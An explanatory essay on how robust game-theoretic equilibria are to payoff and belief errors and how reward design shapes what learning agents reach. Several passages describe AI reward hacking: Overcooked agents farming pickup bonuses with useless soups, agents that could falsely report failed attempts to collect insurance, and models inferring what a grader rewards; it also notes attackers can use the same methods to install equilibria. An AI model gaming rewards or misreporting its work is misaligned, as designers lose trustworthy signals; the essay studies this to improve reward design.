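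$$\sum_i p_i < 1.$$

Hunting hare is best if the other hunter does so with probability at least $1/4$. The two hunters' thresholds sum to $1/2$, so the hare equilibrium is robust. For hunting stag, each threshold is $3/4$ and the sum is $3/2$, which fails the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the stag equilibrium could still be robust. But Kajii and Morris also show that in almost all two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant one is robust.

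The sum matters because it limits how far doubt can spread. Call an event common $p$-belief if each player $i$ gives it probability at least $p_i$, each gives probability at least $p_i$ to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. If the players all know that the ordinary payoffs apply with probability $1-\varepsilon$, then this fact is common $p$-belief with probability at least

$$1 - \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - \min_i p_i}{1 - \sum_i p_i}.$$

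For hare the fraction is 1.5. So in any two-player game where, 98% of the time, both hunters know that the ordinary payoffs apply, there is an equilibrium in which both hunt hare at least 97% of the time. When the sum is 1 or more, no such bound exists, because one can arrange the players' information so that an event is almost certain but never common $p$-belief, as happens for stag in the email game.

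This test becomes too strict as the number of players grows. With ten hunters, the hare equilibrium still needs a probability of $1/4$ from each, so the total is 2.5 and it fails the test, even though hunting stag is riskier when it takes ten people than when it takes two. Later conditions avoid this problem by using a potential function, one function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. For two hunters, the potential is 3 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. For ten, it is 27 if all hunt hare and still 1 if all hunt stag. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, report a theorem by Takashi Ui that the profile with the highest potential is robust, so the hare equilibrium is robust in both cases.

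Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, studied games with two actions in which each player gains more from an action when more of the others take it. They showed that in almost all of these games, a profile is robust exactly when it maximises a monotone potential, which is a looser kind of potential.

### How this differs from surviving a known payoff change

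A strategically robust equilibrium has to survive small payoff changes that apply in every situation. Robustness to incomplete information allows huge changes in rare situations, and players may be unsure whether they are in one. Neither property implies the other:

| Equilibrium | Unchanged by every small known payoff change | Robust to incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | Yes | Yes |
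| Both hunt stag | Yes | No |
| Everyone plays safe in the circle game below | Yes | No |
| Even randomising in matching pennies | No | Yes |

Kajii and Morris's circle game adds a safe action, which always earns $1/4$, to Jordan's matching pennies, where each of three players wins 1 by differing from the next and loses 1 by matching. Showing heads or tails earns 0 if the next player plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and it is strict with a margin of $1/4$. Now suppose that in rare situations one player is certain to show heads. A player who thinks the next player is at least two-thirds likely to show heads expects to earn at least $1/3$ by showing tails, so it stops playing safe. The player who wins by differing from it then has a reason to show heads, and the same reasoning continues around the circle indefinitely. Kajii and Morris arrange the players' information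 so that nobody ever plays safe, however rare the original situation is, which shows that an equilibrium can fail in this way even when it is unique.

Matching pennies passes the test only on average. In an email version of the game, each player always has a definite best choice given what it has seen, but that choice alternates as more emails arrive, so each side of the coin comes up about half the time. An auditor that plays this way looks random to anyone who cannot see its information.

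### Beliefs can also favour stag

Private uncertainty can also lead both hunters to hunt stag. This happens in the email game if the unusual hares are worth −1 instead of 5 and occur half the time, and each email has a 70% chance of going missing. Hunter 1 then hunts stag when hares are worth −1. Hunter 2 hunts stag if no email arrives, because stag then yields at least 2.35 on average and hare yields 0.65. At every later stage, a hunter thinks there is a 77% chance that the missing email is their own last one rather than the reply to it, which is just above the 75% that stag requires. Both hunters therefore always hunt stag, even after they have confirmed many times that hares are worth 3.

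Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that this holds generally. An action is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. For any rationalizable action, a slight change in the player's beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one. The change is slight in that the new beliefs almost match the old ones up to some high level of beliefs about beliefs. In the stag hunt, both stag and hare are rationalizable, so beliefs that look almost identical can lead to either.

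This is compatible with Kajii and Morris's result because they measure closeness differently. They require the ordinary payoffs to be very likely before anyone learns anything, whereas in the modified email game both hunters know that hares are worth 3 in only 15% of hunts. Weinstein and Yildiz also assume that every action could be dominant under some possible payoffs. Penta (2013) objects in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that this test is often unnecessarily demanding, since it drops every assumption about payoffs that the players share.

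### When this applies to trained agents

Game theorists proved these results for players who form beliefs about each other, so we should be careful when applying them to AI systems. The problem arises only if each agent's policy depends on its own estimate of the reward. For example, two coding agents might each read a task, estimate how much a quick patch would earn, and use that estimate to decide whether to build a shared tool. A language model can also infer from its instructions what a grader is likely to reward. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 that appeared to do this.

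Training rewards that differ between agents are an ordinary payoff perturbation if they stay fixed and the policies never observe them. Suppose one agent's training reward gives 3.3 for a hare and the other's gives 2.8. Neither policy can respond to a number it doesn't receive, so each learns from its own payoffs. Both errors are below half the margin, so hunting stag together remains a strict equilibrium. Random grading errors that arrive only after the agents have acted do not create the problem either, because they average out.

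The global-game result also requires the hunters' estimates to be related. Their errors are independent, but both hunters estimate the value of the same hare, so a high estimate suggests that the other hunter's is high too. The result changes if each hunter has an independent chance of meeting an unusually valuable hare, because one hunter's estimate then reveals nothing about the other's. van Damme and Carlsson's analysis of that case implies that two hunters can keep hunting stag after ordinary estimates of 3 as long as each has at most a 25% chance of an unusual hare. With ten hunters, the limit is about 3%. Coding agents that estimate the value of the same patch are closer to the global game, while agents whose reward models make unrelated mistakes are closer to the independent case.

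Finally, some estimates have to be extreme enough to make an agent abandon the equilibrium whatever the others do. If no agent ever estimates a hare at 4 or more, always hunting stag remains an equilibrium. But that protection is fragile. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) studies a two-player game of this kind in which no action is ever dominant, and finds that always choosing the risk-dominant action is still robust to further uncertainty about payoffs and beliefs. A designer who relies on the stag equilibrium therefore needs to know that extreme estimates never occur, not just that they are rare.

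A more direct remedy is to give all the agents the same estimate and tell them that they share it. Morris and Shin (2007) note in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* that whether a global game has a unique outcome depends on how precise private information is compared with public information, and that public information can bring back several equilibria. If both coding agents act only on one shared score for the patch, neither has to guess what the other saw, and building the tool together is a strict equilibrium at any score below 4. The score may still be wrong, and both agents writing patches is also still an equilibrium.

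## Undesired robust equilibria and reward design

The margin of an equilibrium does not measure how good the outcome is for the players or the designer, so a designer would like to remove some very robust equilibria. The theorems showing that a good equilibrium survives small reward errors also show that a bad one survives small corrections to the rewards.

### Bad outcomes that survive corrections

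In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is strict with a margin of 1. The agents reach it by responding to rewards they see correctly, without the kind of mistaken beliefs that can sustain sycophancy.

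Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating. Defection still earns 0.5 more, so the agents still learn to defect. Only a bonus above 1 changes where training ends, so a designer who raises it in small steps will at first see no improvement in the final behaviour and may wrongly conclude that bonuses do not work.

In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which both hunt hare has a margin of 3, and raising the reward for a shared stag does not reduce it, because the margin compares hunting hare with hunting stag alone. Even if a shared stag were worth 100, a hunter whose partner always hunts hare would still lose 3 by switching to stag. At that reward, if each hunter had learned to hunt stag only 1% of the time, stag would earn 1 on average, against 3 for hare, and both would keep moving towards hare.

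### How learning selects among strict equilibria

When a game has several strict equilibria, the starting point determines which one FTRL reaches. In the stag hunt, only 16% of random starts lead to stag. But most training does not start at a random point. An untrained policy, for example, often chooses among its actions about equally, which favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended risk dominance to games that are not symmetric. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of each player's loss from deviating alone. In the stag hunt, the products are $1 \times 1 = 1$ for stag and $3 \times 3 = 9$ for hare.

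In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed that rare mistakes favour the same equilibrium. Suppose ten hunters meet at random. In each round, every hunter plays the best reply to the share of the group that hunted stag in the previous round, but with probability 1% does the opposite. If everybody hunts stag, three simultaneous mistakes lower the share to 70%, below the 75% required for stag to be the best reply, and the group switches to hare. This happens about once in 8,800 rounds. Switching back takes eight mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 230 trillion rounds. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent hunting hare approaches 100%, which makes hunting hare the only stochastically stable equilibrium. The analysis of global games showed that private errors in estimating the payoffs lead to the same equilibrium.

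This prediction applies to the very long run. With 100 hunters, the group leaves the stag equilibrium only if at least 26 of them make mistakes in the same round, and the chance of that in any round is about 3 in $10^{29}$. A large group that starts at stag will stay there longer than any training run lasts.

The prediction also depends on how agents treat risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, if the population is large enough. Suppose each of the ten hunters maximises $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{u_i}]$, which gives more weight to good outcomes than the average payoff does. Stag is then the better choice if the other hunter chooses it more than 36% of the time. It now takes four mistakes to leave hare and seven to leave stag.

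A designer can use this without changing every agent. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that the better equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one when enough of the agents are sufficiently risk-seeking. Changing too few agents can instead produce a polarised equilibrium. For a single choice, making an agent risk-seeking in this way is equivalent to changing its reward from $u_i$ to $e^{u_i}$, because maximising $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{u_i}]$ is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[e^{u_i}]$. The hunters behave as if the rewards were 54.6 for a shared stag, 20.1 for a hare and 1 for a failed stag hunt.

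### Which equilibria trained agents reach

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, tested equilibrium selection in neural networks that learn from many different games. In each training step, two networks received the full payoff tables of new random games, and each produced a mixed strategy for its own player. Each network adjusted its weights to reduce its own squared regret. After about a billion games, Condorelli and Furlan tested the pair on 131,072 new ones.

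In two-by-two games with several equilibria, the networks played the risk-dominant one 99% of the time. Even when another equilibrium was better for both players, they chose the risk-dominant one in 97.6% of cases and the better one in only 1.5%. With three actions per player, these figures were 65% and 29% respectively. Condorelli and Furlan therefore warn against assuming that learning favours risk dominance in larger games.

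They also tried hiding the other player's payoffs. Each network then learned to play the action that does best on average against a random opponent, which in the stag hunt is hunting hare. A similar problem in reinforcement learning is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers an action that goes reasonably well with many partner actions over one that goes very well with the right partner action.

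A better starting point did not prevent this in *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation (Sampat, 2026). Sampat first trained two networks on about two million stag hunts designed to teach them to hunt stag. The networks then chose the better equilibrium in 99.5% of test games where it was not risk-dominant. Sampat then trained them on three million random games, and early in this phase the figure fell to zero. In some games the networks switched to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and in others they randomised.

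Cooperation was clearly lost, but it is less clear what replaced it. At the end, the larger of the two players' regrets averaged 14% of the payoff range, compared with 0.1% for Condorelli and Furlan's networks and 26% for random play, so Sampat's networks had not learned to play equilibria well. Still, the result suggests that training on other games can move a network out of the basin its designers put it in, because the network uses the same weights in every game. The theory of a single game leaves out this problem.

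Noise can also lead agents to a worse equilibrium even when the better one is risk-dominant. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, illustrate this with the following game, where the first number is agent 1's reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

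The equilibrium where both agents play A is better for both and has a margin of 6, against 2 for the one where both play B. If each agent starts by choosing at random, A gives an average reward of 6 and B gives 4, so the expected gradient points towards A. But if the agents play four rounds and happen to choose different actions from each other every time, each agent sees a reward of 0 for A and 6 for B, and shifts towards B.

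Such errors are common in small batches. With four rounds of random play, an agent's estimated gradient points towards B about 26% of the time, even if the agent knows exactly how much better or worse than average each outcome is. With 100 rounds, the figure is about 1%. Corrado and Hanna reduce the error without collecting more data. During data collection, a central policy chooses both agents' actions and makes combinations that have come up too rarely more likely. Across their test games, this raised the probability of reaching the best outcome by 10–20%.

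Changing the learning rule can also enlarge the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compared two methods in a stag hunt from the same 441 starting points. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of them, compared with 42.6% for a method in which agents account for each other's learning. The additional successes came from starting points near the boundary between the basins.

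Giving all agents the same reward does not solve the selection problem either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a team with a common reward is equivalent to a single decision-maker only if a central planner chooses all the actions. When several joint actions are good, agents that learn independently still have to settle on the same one.

### The smallest change that creates a margin

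Instead of relying on the starting point or the algorithm, a designer can change the game. Let $u_i$ be the original rewards, $\hat u_i$ the new training rewards, and $a^*$ the profile that the designer wants. The cheapest change that gives $a^*$ a margin of at least $m$ solves

$$\min_{\hat u} \sum_i \sum_a |\hat u_i(a) - u_i(a)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat u_i(a^*) - \hat u_i(a_i; a^*_{-i}) \ge m$$

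for every player $i$ and every other action $a_i$. This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it quickly. It changes only the rewards at the target and at deviations by a single player. For three agents with ten actions each, that is 28 of the 1,000 combinations.

If a player has only one tempting deviation, raising the target reward and lowering the deviation reward by the same amount are equally effective. If there are several, raising the target reward makes all of them less attractive at once, while the alternative is to lower each deviation's reward separately. A designer who wants to minimize the largest single change, instead of the total, should make half the change to the target reward and half to the reward for each tempting deviation. For example, adding 2 to a margin then means raising the target reward by 1 and lowering the deviation rewards by 1, which is the half-margin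 rule in reverse.

This program makes the target an equilibrium but does not remove the others. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, require the target to be the only equilibrium. They study two-player zero-sum games, and their target may be mixed. In a one-step game, they show that a profile is the only equilibrium exactly when it meets three conditions:

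- Every action that a player uses in the target earns that player the same payoff.
- Every other action earns strictly less.
- A matrix built from the payoffs of the actions in use is invertible.

Such a game exists whenever both players use the same number of actions in the target and the desired value, or some value in the desired range, lies strictly within the range of allowed payoffs.

To find a small change, Wu and colleagues replace "strictly less" with "less by at least a small positive number $\iota$" and temporarily drop the requirement that the matrix be invertible. The remaining problem is convex with linear constraints, so it is easy to solve. A small random perturbation then makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. They extend the method to games with many steps.

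For a pure target, $\iota$ is the margin, and the matrix is always invertible. A strict equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is therefore the only equilibrium. For a mixed target the guarantee is more fragile, because a slight reward error would move the equilibrium and learning might cycle around it. Wu and colleagues note that if players know the payoffs only to within some uncertainty, no change can generally give all the games they consider possible the same mixed equilibrium. Earlier work on attacks that corrupt training data therefore assumed a pure target.

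Real reward schemes often allow only a few values, such as grades from A to F. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to a game's rewards when every reward must come from a fixed list. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium requires at least three values, because player 1's payoff must fall if player 1 deviates and rise if player 2 deviates. In other games, two values are enough. The designer gives each player the higher value for their target action and the lower value for any other action, which makes the target action strictly better whatever the others do.

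Their algorithm tries each permitted value for the target action. For each one, it rounds every competing reward to the nearest permitted value, and if the result is not below the target's, lowers it to the next permitted value that is. It then keeps the solution that changes the rewards least. This solution is exact because "strictly less" means at least one step lower on a fixed list. The spacing of the list therefore guarantees a minimum margin. With the values 0, 3 and 6, every strict equilibrium has a margin of at least 3.

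Both groups point out that attackers can use the same methods to install equilibria that suit them.

### Repairing the stag hunt

A designer can raise the margin of the stag equilibrium from 1 to 3 by increasing the reward for a shared stag from 4 to 6, or by cutting the reward for hunting hare against a stag hunter from 3 to 1. Each change adds 2 per hunter to the linear program's objective, but the cut requires no extra reward once both hunt stag.

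The two designs have identical effects on learning. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, paying 6 for a shared stag gives stag an average advantage of $6p - 3$. With the cut, the advantage is

$$4p - [p + 3(1-p)] = 6p - 3.$$

FTRL responds only to payoff differences between an agent's actions, so agents that observe exact average payoffs follow the same path under both designs. They learn to hunt stag if both start with a probability of hunting stag above 50%, instead of 75%.

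Neither design weakens the hare equilibrium, whose margin is still 3. To remove it, the designer has to change the rewards when only one hunter hunts stag. With 0, 3 and 4 as the permitted rewards, Han and colleagues' algorithm raises the reward for hunting stag alone from 0 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. Hunting stag then always earns 1 more than hunting hare. The extra reward protects a hunter whose partner hunts hare, and the designer doesn't have to give it once both hunt stag.

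| Change to the rewards | Margin of stag | Margin of hare | Random starts that lead to stag | Reward when both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 16% | 4 |
| 6 for a shared stag | 3 | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| 1 for hare against stag | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| 4 for hunting stag alone | 1 | Not an equilibrium | 100% | 4 |
| 1 for hare against stag and 4 for hunting stag alone | 3 | Not an equilibrium | 100% | 4 |

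The results for random starts again assume multiplicative weights in continuous time. Insurance enlarges the basin of the stag equilibrium more than the other single changes do, but it leaves that equilibrium's margin at 1, so stag would stop being an equilibrium if the reward for every hare were more than 1 point too high. The last row combines the benefits of the cut and the insurance.

The advantage of insurance grows with group size. If a hunt needs all ten hunters, paying 6 for a successful hunt lowers the starting probability that stag requires from 96.9% to only 92.6%. Lowering it to 50% would take a payment of 1,536, because ten hunters who each turn up half the time rarely all turn up together. Insurance that pays 4 to anyone whose stag hunt fails makes stag the better choice in a group of any size.

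The same approach works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 5 turns the game into a stag hunt. Cooperation gains a margin of 1, but defection keeps its margin of 1, so agents need to start above 50% cooperation to learn to cooperate. A bonus of 2 for cooperating, whatever the other agent does, makes cooperation the only equilibrium.

### When the added rewards are wrong

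The added rewards may be as inaccurate as the original ones, but small errors in their size do little harm. If a bonus of 2 for a shared stag comes out as 1.5, it still raises the margin by 1.5. A larger margin also limits the damage from errors elsewhere. If training over-rewards every hare by 0.5, the stag basin shrinks from 50% to about 38% of random starts under the first two designs, and from 16% to 4.5% under the original rewards.

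The greater danger is that agents collect the added reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Insurance is especially easy to exploit this way because it pays for attempts instead of results. Suppose a hunter can catch a hare and then report a failed stag hunt. This earns $3 + 4 = 7$, more than the 4 from a shared stag, so hunting stag together is no longer an equilibrium. Two coding agents would have the same incentive if the designer paid for unfinished work on the shared tool and could not tell a serious attempt from a token one. A bonus for a working tool is harder to collect dishonestly but does less to get cooperation started.

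The cut in the reward for hunting hare against a stag hunter has a different weakness. Once both agents reliably hunt stag, the cut almost never applies, so the designer gets little new data on whether it still works and may not notice an error until an agent starts to exploit it.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, allow for such errors from the start. A designer with a limited budget places bonuses in an environment to steer a single agent, but does not know exactly how the agent perceives them. In one example, the agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or take a route past a bonus square to a goal worth 2. With a bonus of exactly 1 the routes tie, so even a tiny misperception can make the agent choose the wrong one. With a bonus of 1.2, the agent takes the intended route as long as it undervalues the bonus by less than 0.2. They define a design's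 margin as the largest total error in the bonuses that leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. They prove that a design with a positive margin exists whenever the designer can get the best achievable outcome without spending the whole budget, assuming the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour.

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, describe a multi-agent failure. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the team its reward of 20, but the game's built-in bonuses also give a chef 5 for picking up any cooked soup. After training with these bonuses, the agents delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None earned the reward, and 386 contained a single onion.

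The bonus for useless soup was only part of the problem. The built-in scheme also rewarded only the chef who put an onion in the pot, so the chef who supplied it had little reason to help. When Urgun and Gungor kept the same bonuses but divided them equally between the chefs, the average return rose from 0.4 to 65.6. A designer who checks only the team's total reward would miss this problem, because both schemes give the same total for the same actions.

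They then had a language model repair the reward. For recorded situations, a diagnostic program compared a chef's reward for acting with its reward for standing still, in effect measuring a margin over a single step. In the test run, penalising invalid soups produced no useful deliveries on its own. The agents began to deliver valid soups only when the reward also gave the supplier some of the credit. The final version averaged 87.2, against 65.6 for the equally divided bonuses, but with five training runs per version the difference could be due to chance.

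A designer can limit exposure to faulty bonuses by withdrawing them once agents will keep learning the desired behaviour without them. Suppose two stag hunters each start with a 60% probability of hunting stag and use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, and a bonus raises the reward for a shared stag from 4 to 6. Their probability of hunting stag rises to 73% and then 92%. The designer can then restore the original reward, because both hunters are above 75% and will keep moving towards stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer has to keep the bonus, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium under the original rewards and agents that keep learning after the bonus ends will go back to defecting.
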